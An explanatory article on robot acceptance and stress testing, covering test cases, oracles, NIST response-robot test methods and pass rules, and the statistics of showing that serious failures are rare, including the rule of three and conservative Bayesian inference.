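# Acceptance testing and stress testing of robots: why success on routine tasks does not establish safety

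## What is the difference between testing that a robot works and testing how it fails?

Robot testing means running a robot, or part of one, under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Engineers may do this to show a buyer that the robot does its job, or to find out how it fails. In an acceptance test, they run the whole robot against agreed requirements, and a customer or user decides from the results whether to accept it. A stress test is any test designed to make the robot fail, whether with a rare situation, a nonsensical sensor reading or more data than its computer can process. In software standards, the term has a narrower meaning, which is running a system beyond its expected peak load or with less memory or computing power than it needs. "Overload test" is a clearer name for that kind of test.

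*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robot testing, uses a restaurant robot as its running example, which suits both kinds of test. The robot is a TIAGo, a wheeled machine with one arm, laser sensors, a depth camera and a touchscreen. It takes orders, carries food from the kitchen and clears tables. Its navigation requirements are to reach places such as the customer tables on its own, not crash into people, and not exceed 0.8 metres per second, a slow walk.

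### One delivery, tested four ways

A test case has four parts. The precondition is the state of the robot and its surroundings before the test. The input is what the testers then give the robot, from a single command to an entire simulated world. The expected outcome is the behaviour required during the test, and the postcondition is the state the robot and its surroundings should be in at the end.

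Chur and colleagues give one such case for a delivery to Table 3, shown in the first column below. If developers run it in a simulator, it is an ordinary system test. It becomes an acceptance test when the robot drives through a realistic restaurant, with guests and moving obstacles, and its future users judge the result. The other columns are illustrative examples of stress tests based on the same delivery.

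| | Acceptance test | Edge case | Invalid sensor value | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Robot on, located in the kitchen, restaurant map loaded | The same, but chairs narrow the aisle and a child sits on the floor behind one of them | As in the acceptance test | As in the acceptance test |
| Input | Command to drive to the coordinates of Table 3 | The same command | The same command, while the laser sensor reports negative distances for two seconds | The same command, plus simulated obstacle data at many times the normal rate |
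| Expected outcome | Collision-free path, moving obstacles avoided, never above 0.8 m/s | No contact with the child, never above 0.8 m/s; a detour or a stop is acceptable | The robot slows or stops; no contact, never above 0.8 m/s | The robot still brakes in time for people; other work may wait |
| Postcondition | Robot at rest within 0.3 m of the table, completion signal sent | Robot at the table, or at a standstill with a call for staff | Fault in the log; robot moves again only on valid readings | Normal response times once the extra load ends |

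In the acceptance test, the robot must deliver the food and stay within its limits on contact and speed. In the stress tests, it must still stay within those limits but doesn't have to deliver the food. Each limit is a safety invariant, a condition that must hold whatever the input. Chur and colleagues give the speed cap as an example of a property that a software tool can check automatically while it varies the timing, order and content of the messages inside the robot.

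A test also needs an oracle, the rule or person that decides whether a run passed. For the speed cap, this only means comparing the logged speed with 0.8. An oracle for avoiding people is much harder to define, because a robot that meets a guest in the aisle might wait, go round or ask the guest to move, and any of these can be right. Chur and colleagues list this "oracle problem" among the field's open challenges, because physical interaction and varying hardware make it hard to tell correct, acceptable and wrong behaviour apart.

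### Doing the task and doing no harm

Reliability is how consistently a robot does its task. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm, whether or not the task succeeds. In a column in Communications of the ACM, an engineer with nearly 40 years in software and safety gives the example of a gun that is equally reliable in a large deserted area and a crowded mall, but safe to fire only in the deserted area. The engineer argues that most safety-critical systems have a mission and constraints on how they may carry it out, and that failing the mission is not in itself a hazard.

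Suppose guests fill the aisle, the restaurant robot stops two metres short of Table 3, and the soup goes cold. The robot has failed its delivery test and harmed nobody. (Where it stops does matter. The same halt in front of a fire exit could be dangerous, so safety depends on the surroundings as well as the robot.)

Conversely, a robot can complete its task dangerously. In one task from *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to move a coffee can onto a plate while the can is propping up a white bottle. The arm moves the can to the plate, but the bottle falls. The usual oracle for such tasks checks only where the can ends up, so it counts the run as a success. Luo and colleagues call this an "unsafe success". Each of their 97 tasks has at least one direct but unsafe way to reach the goal and at least one safe way, with one oracle for the goal and another for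 safety.

They then ran four learned policies, which are robot controllers trained from data instead of written by hand. Some were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. With a plain instruction, the policies reached the goal in 33.74% of runs and did so safely in 9.84%. They reached it unsafely in the other 23.90%, so 70.84% of successful runs broke the safety condition.

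That result does not estimate what happens in an ordinary kitchen, because Luo and colleagues put a hazard into every task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) left existing routine benchmark tasks unchanged and scored the recorded runs for safety. Fifteen policies with more than 90% success on tabletop tasks still broke at least one safety limit in 18–28% of their runs. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. Some of these violations are slight. For example, a robot breaks a limit if it pushes a neighbouring object more than 5 millimetres, or tilts a carried object more than 15 degrees when the task does not require it. The scenes also contained no people. Even so, the success rates did not show how roughly the robots had completed the tasks.

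Counting only violations misleads in the other direction. Of the four policies that Luo and colleagues ran, GR00T had the lowest violation rate on tasks about the state left at the end (39.33%), but it completed only 10.62% of tasks overall. They suspect that it seldom got far enough to put anything down badly. A robot that never moved would also score very well on this measure, so testers need both the success rate and the violation rate.

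A robot can also meet its requirements without meeting people's needs. The engineer in Communications of the ACM writes that testing can show whether software agrees with its requirements, but not whether the requirements are any good, and that flawed requirements lie behind virtually all the software-related accidents the engineer has studied. This is one person's reading of several hundred accidents, not a systematic count. The restaurant robot's requirements show the problem on a small scale. Chur and colleagues write that the robot's speed must adapt when it carries food or liquids, but their list of requirements, which they call incomplete, contains only the fixed cap. A robot that turned a corner at 0.79 metres per second with a tray of hot soup would therefore pass.

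### How testers choose the cases

The operational design domain is the range of conditions, such as place, speed, light and weather, in which the designers intend the robot to work. For the restaurant robot, it might be one dining room with a dry, level floor and indoor lighting. The operational profile is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. For example, the robot might make hundreds of trips past seated guests for every trip on which a child runs out from under a table.

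Acceptance tests use cases from inside the domain, mostly ones that resemble common situations in the profile, because the buyer wants to know how the robot performs in ordinary use. Stress testers can ignore how often a case occurs and choose cases near the edge of the domain, just past it, or wherever they suspect a weakness. A test is adversarial if a person or an algorithm picks the next case because it is likely to make this particular robot fail. Falsification is an automated search for any input that makes the system break a stated requirement.

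A robot that fails half of its stress tests will not necessarily fail half of its deliveries. Passing an acceptance test shows little about how the robot would respond to a child under the table, and even a long run of routine trips is weak evidence about rare, serious failures. Developers who must argue that a robot is acceptably safe for a stated use include both kinds of results in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

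Engineers can run both kinds of test with the same robot in the same room. *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, by Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, studies a ten-month test campaign at Kelo, a small company that makes a disinfection robot. The robot carries six ultraviolet lamps and has to switch them off when its cameras detect a person nearby. In planned endurance tests, the engineers measured how long the robot took to disinfect various rooms, which is what a customer would ask about. The same tests also covered how it handled increasingly large areas, which hardware failed under strain, and whether people would have received too much ultraviolet light. These were the developers' own tests, and no customer based a decision on them, but the same set-up evidently served several purposes.

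The two kinds of testing differed in their choice of cases. For person detection, the engineers drew up a table of sensor configurations against distances. They sorted its cells into three groups: confident detection or no danger, uncertain, and confident failure. They concentrated on the uncertain cells and their borders. If a person standing where the sensors work well moves a few steps further away, a routine case becomes a stress case. Two or three times a week, the team also tested without a formal plan, and one developer looked for "ways to break the robot". Ortega and colleagues report that the team added relevant edge cases from those sessions to the planned tests.

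### Edge cases, bad data, overload and interference

An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits that the designers planned for. It can arise naturally, without any fault or ill will. BSI's vocabulary entry *Edge case* (2022) limits the term to a single rare but plausible value and uses "corner case" for combinations. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses it more broadly for automated vehicles, and includes new combinations of ordinary things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. The broader usage fits the restaurant better, because chairs, children and narrow aisles are each ordinary but can create an edge case together. Severe car crashes are also rare per mile, and Koopman objects to treating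 "rare" as "unimportant".

A robot can also receive invalid data, like the negative distance in the table, even when its surroundings are ordinary. Robustness testing checks whether a system still works correctly when inputs are invalid or conditions are stressful. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) describes a robustness testing tool for ground vehicles. It alters messages as they pass through the vehicle's internal network, mixing exceptional values with normal ones, while a separate monitor checks the safety invariants.

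An overloaded robot can fail even when every value it receives is correct. If it receives too many values or its processor is too busy, it reacts late, and the restaurant robot brakes for where a guest stood a second ago. Chur and colleagues found a tool that stress-tests robot arms by maximising processor load, but they found no robotics papers that target load or volume tests.

In deliberate interference, somebody wants the robot to fail, and a competent attacker will send values that look right. Chur and colleagues cite work in which testers injected false but plausible distance readings, fitted to the robot's state and surroundings. A simple range check would catch a reading of minus two metres but miss a reading of four metres when the wall is one metre away. Interference differs from adversarial testing, in which the tester looks for weaknesses and may well find them in natural edge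 cases that involve no attacker.

The categories sometimes overlap. A glass partition that returns no usable laser reading is both an edge case in the robot's environment and a source of bad data for its software.

### What researchers have studied

The paper by Chur and colleagues is a mapping study, which sorts the literature into categories without pooling its results. They searched Scopus for "Robot AND Test" in titles and abstracts, within computer science and engineering, and kept full papers of at least six pages with robotics keywords, which gave 21,068 papers. Screening by title left 705, and screening by abstract left 249. The screening involved a good deal of judgement. When two authors independently checked the same papers, they agreed on half of 60 titles and 71% of 160 abstracts. They report that 198 papers remained after further reading, although the exclusions they list would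 leave 192. A manual search, aimed especially at topics the database search had missed, added 49 more, bringing the total to 247.

The largest group, 59 papers, concerns the test environment, and 43 of those deal with simulation. Another 47 concern black-box techniques, in which testers derive cases from a system's specified behaviour without looking at its code, and 41 concern field tests. Only eight concern fuzzing, which feeds software large volumes of random or partly random inputs. Six papers are classified under acceptance tests, seven under integration tests, four under end-to-end tests of the complete robot, and three under tests of small software units.

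The count of six seems inconsistent with their conclusion that system-level testing, including acceptance testing, dominates the robotics literature. They probably also regard simulation and field studies as tests of the whole robot, even when they file those papers under other headings. Six is therefore the number of papers about acceptance testing as a subject, not the number of times anyone has put a complete robot through its agreed task. The study also does not cover the tests that manufacturers run for their customers and never publish.

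## How is a robot acceptance test built, and what does a pass prove?

Manufacturers and customers usually keep the results of robot acceptance tests private, but response robots are an exception. Bomb squads, firefighters and soldiers operate these robots remotely, for example to inspect a suspicious package or search a collapsed building. Since 2005, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed public tests for them with funding from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the standards body ASTM International has adopted many of the tests. NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* covers the purchase process from first listing needs to checking the robot on delivery.

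### Building the test

The buyer starts with the missions the robot must carry out and picks tests to represent them, usually 20 to 30, of which five to ten matter most. For each test, the buyer sets a target and a lower limit below which the robot is unacceptable. For a light reconnaissance robot, the most important tests might include climbing wet steel stairs at 45 degrees and inspecting the underside of a vehicle with 20 centimetres of clearance.

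NIST advises buyers drawing up such a list to look at the combinations of capabilities that existing robots have achieved and set their limits accordingly, because requirements often conflict. A bigger battery, for example, lets the robot travel further but makes it harder to carry. Following this advice keeps the purchase realistic, but it also means that what counts as acceptable depends partly on what robots on the market can already do.

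Next, the testers record the robot's battery, radio, sensors and arm, weigh it, and photograph it against a measured grid. The robot must keep this configuration for every test. Otherwise a manufacturer could take the arm off for the stairs and put it back on for the door, and the buyer would own a robot that can't do both in the same configuration. If anyone changes the configuration, the robot must repeat all the tests.

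The apparatus is deliberately inexpensive and abstract so that other test sites can build it too. Many courses use rough wooden board, which gives about as much grip as dusty concrete. The courses come in three sizes, with at least 0.6, 1.2 or 2.4 metres of sideways clearance. The buyer chooses the size that matches the place where the robot will work, whatever the robot's own size, so a robot that has to search an aircraft cabin is tested in the narrowest version. The operator sits out of sight and earshot and relies entirely on the robot's cameras and controls. The manufacturer supplies an expert operator, so the score is the best that anyone should expect from the robot.

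A test form in NIST's *Maneuvering and Mobility Tests* (2021) shows how simple the scoring can be. On a 30-metre course, the robot drives forward along a line, keeping it between its wheels or tracks, then goes round an obstacle and comes back. Each completed lap earns one point, unless the line becomes visible beside the robot, someone touches the robot or helps the operator, or the robot disturbs the apparatus so that someone has to reset it. This test has an easy oracle, in the previous section's terms, because anyone standing beside the course can see whether a lap counts.

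Testers also record why a lap failed. When a robot gets stuck or breaks down, the operator may take up to ten minutes to return it to the start and repair it, using only the tools listed beforehand and no spare parts beyond things like tape and cable ties. Each repair gets its own form, with the symptom, the remedy and the time taken. If the right track comes off in several different tests, the manufacturer knows which part to examine.

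### What the pass rule proves

NIST normally aims to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence. A robot meets this standard with no failures in 10 repetitions, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30. Testers may stop after 10 repetitions without a failure. If the robot fails any of them, they run 10 more, and if it has failed at least twice in those 20, they run another 10.

The binomial distribution shows how much evidence this provides. Suppose that the robot succeeds with probability p in every repetition, and that no repetition affects another. The probability of exactly k failures in n repetitions is then

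C(n, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k repetitions fail. For a robot that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the chance of ten clean repetitions is 0.8^10, or 10.7%. The chance of at most one failure in 20 is 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or 6.9%. Adding up the four terms for zero to three failures in 30 gives 12.3%.

Each version of the rule is therefore stricter than its label when used alone. But the stages give a robot three chances to pass. Our 80% robot passes after the first ten repetitions, with no failures, in 10.7% of cases. In another 2.9%, it fails once in the first ten repetitions and not at all in the second ten. In a further 5.9%, it needs all 30 repetitions and ends with two or three failures. The staged procedure therefore passes this robot in 19.5% of cases, just under the 20% that 80% confidence allows.

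The same calculation for other robots gives these chances of passing:

| True success rate | 10 repetitions, no failure | 20 repetitions, at most 1 | 30 repetitions, at most 3 | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 39.2% | 64.7% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 73.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The rule separates poor robots from good ones quite well for a test that often takes less than an hour. Its "80% confidence" means that a robot whose true success rate is 80% or lower will pass at most about one time in five. It doesn't mean that a robot which passed has an 80% chance of being reliable, because that chance also depends on how many of the robots tested were unreliable.

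A buyer may want more than 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate after ten clean repetitions is about 26%, the value of q for which (1 − q)^10 = 0.05. A robot that fails about one time in four would still complete all ten repetitions in about one test out of 20. If the testers had fixed the number of repetitions in advance, the bounds would be about 22% for one failure in 20 and 24% for three in 30. Failure rates this high may be acceptable for a bomb-disposal robot on a staircase, where the operator is at a safe distance and can often try again. They would be far too high for a restaurant robot that has to avoid guests.

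The calculation also assumes that the repetitions are independent and equally difficult. But batteries run down, tracks work loose and operators improve with practice. If a track loosens a little on every lap, ten clean laps are weak evidence that the fiftieth will be clean.

All failures also count the same. NIST's sample completed form describes a fictional robot that attempts a staircase 30 times. On one attempt its right track comes off, on another it flips over, and on a third its camera falls off. It still passes, with 27 successes. A buyer would learn more from the list of faults than from the pass.

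### Retries and withheld results

NIST lets manufacturers repeat a test until they get a satisfactory result. Every attempt after the first must run to 30 repetitions, which makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't rule it out. A robot with a true success rate of 80% has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Allowing some retries is reasonable, because without them many good robots would fail a test by bad luck. A robot with a 95% chance of passing each test has only about a 36% chance of passing 20 independent tests at the first attempt. The form includes a trial number, so a buyer can at least check whether the robot passed on its first try.

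Manufacturers may also skip a test or withhold a bad result, and the page is then marked "abstained". NIST allows this so that they can try difficult tests and learn from them without consequences. It tells buyers to treat an abstention on a critical test as a failure until shown otherwise. The policy seems a sensible compromise for developers, but the published scores are therefore a selection of each robot's better results.

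### Before shipping and after delivery

Industrial buyers often divide acceptance into two tests. In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the robot on its own premises before shipping it, when faults are still fairly cheap to correct. In a site acceptance test, the customer checks the installed robot where it will work. The second test can reveal damage in transit, installation mistakes and differences between the two buildings. The restaurant robot might reach every table in the manufacturer's hall but stop halfway across the dining room because the wireless signal is weak near the kitchen.

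NIST proposes a similar sequence for response robots. The buyer chooses a model based on its test results. When the robot arrives, the manufacturer's expert repeats the chosen tests, and the new machine should reach at least 80% of the original score. (This 80% is a ratio between two scores, unlike the 80% reliability above.) If the original robot covered 50 metres a minute on gravel, the delivered one should cover at least 40. The buyer can adjust the percentage, for instance if the configuration has changed slightly.

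The repeat test can catch a badly made unit, but it shows less about how the robot will perform with the buyer's staff, because it uses the same kind of course and an expert operator. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* therefore suggests giving the staff the same tasks and expressing their success rate as a percentage of the expert's. A score of 40–79% might count as proficient, and 80% or more as expert.

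To get closer to real missions, NIST also built scenarios at a former missile site in Maryland. In one, the robot had to remove suspicious packages from a commuter bus while its operator sat 150 metres away. The packages weighed up to 10 kilograms and lay under seats, on seats and on an overhead shelf. Scenarios like this resemble the job much more than a plywood course does, but testers can't repeat them as exactly, so the scores are harder to compare. NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* presents the standard tests as preparation for regular scenario training, not a replacement for it.

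### How demanding an acceptance test can be

A buyer can include rough treatment in an acceptance test if the job involves it. For one purchase of very light reconnaissance robots, the sponsor needed machines that soldiers could throw over a wall, so NIST built a wall 2.4 metres high. After each throw, the robot had to drive along a circular line, read hazard labels on a barrel and, if it had a microphone, pick up spoken numbers. Developers were reluctant to throw their robots at first. Some then changed the wheels, sprockets or materials so that the robots would survive ten or more throws in a row. NIST reports that the robots finally delivered were clearly more capable and reliable than the ones first tested.

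But most of these tests are short, and some faults appear only after hours of use. Kramer and Murphy addressed this in 2006 with an acceptance procedure for unmanned ground vehicles, one of the few that Chur and colleagues found in the research literature. They noted that customers had more than 100 models of unmanned vehicle to choose from but no general guidelines for a reasonable acceptance test. Their procedure tests the mechanical and electrical parts. A computer operates the robot for six hours, repeatedly exercising all its components, alone and in combination.

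When they applied it to a small robot that one person can carry, they found many failures of kinds users had already seen in the field. This match is more useful than a long list of faults alone, because a test can easily break a robot in ways that never matter in use. Sensor readings during the test also helped predict errors and changes in performance. But they tested only one type of robot, and six hours of exercising motors and electronics cannot show whether a robot will make good decisions around people.

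Military buyers sometimes require much more extensive tests. The magazine Pathfinder International describes an eight-week acceptance trial at sites in Britain and the United States. The trial included driving on several kinds of terrain, lifting weights, battlefield missions, vibration, extreme climates and live firing. Many of these conditions would count as stress in an ordinary workplace, but these robots were meant to operate in them.

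### Acceptance tests that a computer can run

Kramer and Murphy automated how the robot was operated. Developers can also automate the check on whether it has passed. *AAT4IRS* (dos Santos, Hallé and colleagues, 2024) reports that operators of industrial robots usually check a new program by watching the robot or a simulation, and must check it all again when a requirement changes. The paper proposes using a method from business software instead. The team writes each test as a short English text, in which "Given" introduces the starting conditions, "When" the action and "Then" the required result. A programmer links each sentence to code that carries out the step or checks it, so the computer can run the same text that a production manager can read.

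They tried this on a simulated robot arm that takes a box from a conveyor and places it on a delivery table according to its colour. The original requirement was that the box should end up within 0.02 centimetres of its target on each of three axes. While preparing the test, they realised that the starting positions also needed limits, and added 0.02 centimetres for the robot and 0.01 for the box. Writing a test in this form can expose gaps in the requirements before the test is run.

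To measure how well the test detects faults, dos Santos and colleagues made 26 faulty versions of the program, each with a single change. Some versions turned the arm the wrong way or failed to operate the gripper. Eighteen falsified position readings by reversing the sign or adding random noise. They ran the test on all 26 versions five times, and it detected 77% to 81% of the faults each time, with an average of 79%.

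The paper names five faults that escaped, although a score of 77% means that six of the 26 escaped in that round. In all five cases, the test worked as specified, but the fault fell outside its criteria or within its tolerance. In one faulty version, the gripper closed twice, but the test passed because the box still arrived in the right place and the requirement set no time limit. In another, a reading had the wrong sign, but the value was only 0.002 centimetres and the tolerance was ten times as large. In the other three, the added noise stayed within the tolerance.

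The 79% is the share of planted faults that the test caught, not the robot's success rate. It comes from one simulated task, with faults that the researchers chose. Real faults may be harder to detect, particularly if several occur together.

A test like this is most useful for regression checks, in which developers repeat old tests after a change to make sure they haven't broken anything. Once the text and code exist, running the test again in simulation takes very little effort. With physical robots, NIST saves time by repeating only a selection of tests when a manufacturer brings back an improved version. It may repeat tests of endurance, radio range, a slalom and crossing ramps, for example, to confirm that the rest of the machine still performs as before.

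### Choosing and rejecting robots

Acceptance tests also give buyers a fair way to compare robots. In maze-search results from 2011, which NIST reproduces, the robots with recorded scores found between 65% and 100% of 20 targets. Operators could identify between 26% and 100% of the targets their robots found. Buyers could easily miss that difference in a sales demonstration, because a robot that drives right up to an object looks successful even if its operator can't tell what the object is.

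Buyers have relied on such results for large orders. A US military organisation that dealt with improvised bombs used 27 tests to specify a light reconnaissance robot, and initially bought about $32 million worth of robots for field testing in Afghanistan. By NIST's count, the ground-robot tests have helped to specify more than $60 million of purchases. In a less formal assessment in August 2025, first responders spent four days trying out commercial ground robots for the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, and sent a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot across difficult terrain to check on a mock victim.

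For a buyer, a failure is often more informative than a pass. NIST expects that a robot and operator who fail the chosen tests will probably be unable to do the real job either, whereas passing makes success on the job much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The tests are also meant to be familiar, so manufacturers can build the courses themselves and practise on them for as long as they like. A buyer therefore has good reason to reject a robot that still can't climb the stairs with an expert at the controls. A pass shows that the robot can climb stairs its makers had time to prepare for.

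## Why can a long run of routine successes not show that serious failures are rare?

Ten trials without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four. Buyers and regulators want the rate of serious harm to people to be many thousands of times lower than that, and showing this would take many thousands of times as many trials without a failure.

### How many clean hours it takes

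Suppose that a robot has the same probability p of causing serious harm in every hour, and that no hour affects another. The probability that it gets through n hours without causing harm is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need a clean record so long that a robot with rate p would produce it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

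For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. This gives what statisticians call the rule of three:

n ≈ 3/p.

Say a restaurant chain wants to claim that its robots seriously hurt someone less than once per million hours. It would need about 3 million hours of operation without serious harm. One robot running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total, and a hundred robots would take 3.4 years.

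A first year without an accident would show much less. Robots that hurt someone once per million hours have a 42% chance of such a year, and robots that hurt people three times as often still have a 7% chance.

The robots would also have to be far safer than the chain claims to pass a test of this length reliably. Even if they were twice as safe, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without an accident. One accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

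### From aircraft software to self-driving cars

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before robot developers did. A common target for flight-critical systems is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software. They found that even reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers find and correct faults, require too much testing.

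The second was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, so that one version can make up for another's failure. If two versions each failed once in 10,000 hours, independently of each other, they would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Testers would have to run both versions long enough to measure how often they fail together, which would require the long test they were trying to avoid.

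Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, summarise the argument that some systems need such high reliability that demonstrating it through failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. A short calculation shows how little assurance a failure-free record gives. If an observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After one year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%.

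In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower rate, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. That would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles, but few people would accept 50% confidence for a claim about deaths.

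The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. Measuring the death rate takes much longer. The random error in a count of x events is about √x, so to estimate a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, researchers need to observe (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are safer than human drivers, it would take even longer because deaths are rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before the cars went on sale.

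They were more optimistic about common events. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that testers can justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. Such levels are sometimes all a user needs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the example of robots that inspect offshore rigs, whose operators would need only about 3,000 failure-free miles to claim fewer than one failure per 1,000 miles. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The 1993 papers rule out proving very low failure rates by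 testing alone.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three counts every hour as an equally good sample of the robot's future. For a robot, this is rarely true.

Hours without a failure are useful evidence only if the test conditions resemble those of the robot's later work, known as its operational profile. Suppose a child crawls in front of the restaurant robot once every 10,000 hours, and the robot hits the child one time in 100, which makes one collision per million hours. In a family restaurant, children might do this every 100 hours, and the same robot would hit a child every 10,000 hours. Its record in the first restaurant is therefore almost no evidence of how safe it would be in the second. Zhao and colleagues (2020) accordingly treat a significant change of environment as a change in the failure rate. To use the old record, an assessor has to state and justify how the two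 rates relate.

Hours in the same building are also not independent. If 5% of restaurants have a glass partition that the robot can't detect, a test in 20 restaurants has a 36% chance of including no restaurant with one, however many years the test lasts. The rule of three therefore applies to restaurants instead of hours, and the chain would need to test in about 60 to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a partition. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the conclusions.

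Developers also keep changing the software. If the chain installs an update every month, each version runs for only about 73,000 hours across 100 robots. A month without a serious accident then supports an upper limit of about 41 such accidents per million hours, far above the chain's target of one. The developers can count hours from older versions only if they have reason to believe that the update has not made the robot more dangerous.

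One such reason could be a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle and stays the same through every update. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because new driving software changes the failures that the subsystem has to catch. For instance, an update that makes the restaurant robot take corners faster could leave it too little room to brake, even if its braking code has not changed.

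Some developers have instead cited a fall in "disengagements", in which a human safety driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues reject this as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention, and so be less able to take over when needed.

Finally, a robot's log includes only the failures that someone notices and reports. A guest with a mild burn from spilled soup may go home without complaining. The ultraviolet light from Kelo's disinfection robot can injure someone's eyes hours before they feel any pain, so the operator could record a shift with no accidents. If staff notice only half of all accidents, 3 million hours with no recorded accidents support an upper limit of two accidents per million hours, rather than one.

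### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three does not account for what engineers know before the robot starts work. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But when a robot has few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and the assessor can easily introduce unjustified assumptions.

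Conservative Bayesian inference can limit this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the robot meets its engineering goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the safety claim the least support.

For a clean record, the worst case is quite simple. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than the goal ε, and let p be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. In the worst case, a good robot only just meets the goal, and a bad one is only just above p, where it is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The number of clean hours or miles that raises the assessor's confidence to c is then

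n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied their method to RAND's example, assuming that developers aim to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the developers have met this goal needs 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

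For the restaurant chain, suppose the engineering goal is one serious accident per 100 million hours, and the claim is still less than one per million:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 million | 10 months |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 5.9 years |

The saving in the first row comes entirely from the prior, so the argument is only as good as the reasons for the 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, verification of the safety subsystems and experience with similar systems. They also show that under these assumptions, no amount of failure-free driving can support a limit stricter than the original goal.

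Unlike RAND's 95%, the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this car is safe, given the prior. But Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress that the method is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of beliefs, so a prior that is the worst case for one claim may be optimistic for another.

### Earning wider use in stages

A developer still needs a way to collect the first hours of operation without putting many people at risk. In 2022, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini described a method for this called "confidence bootstrapping". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise it as staged deployment linked to conservative predictions. The developer starts with limited use. Each stage without failures supports a prediction about a limited future period, which the developer uses to decide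 how far to expand use.

To see why the size of each stage matters, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the restaurant robot has no fault that could cause serious harm, and assumes nothing about how dangerous it would be otherwise. Let y be the chance that a faulty robot would have got through all the hours so far, and let r be the length of the next stage divided by those hours. After a clean record, the chance that the next stage is also clean is

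(0.9 + 0.1 × y^(1 + r)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × y).

The assessor doesn't know y, so the conservative answer is the lowest value this expression can take. If the next stage is as long as the record so far, that value is 97.4%. If it is ten times as long, the value is only 92.7%, not much better than the 90% the assessor could have guaranteed before the robot had run. A fleet that doubles its total hours at each stage therefore exposes people to less risk than one that expands tenfold after a good first month.

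Introducing a robot in stages is sensible, and it requires much less evidence than proving a very low lifetime failure rate. But the later stages must resemble the earlier ones. If the chain expands from quiet restaurants to family restaurants, or installs new software between stages, the calculation no longer applies without adjustment.

### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

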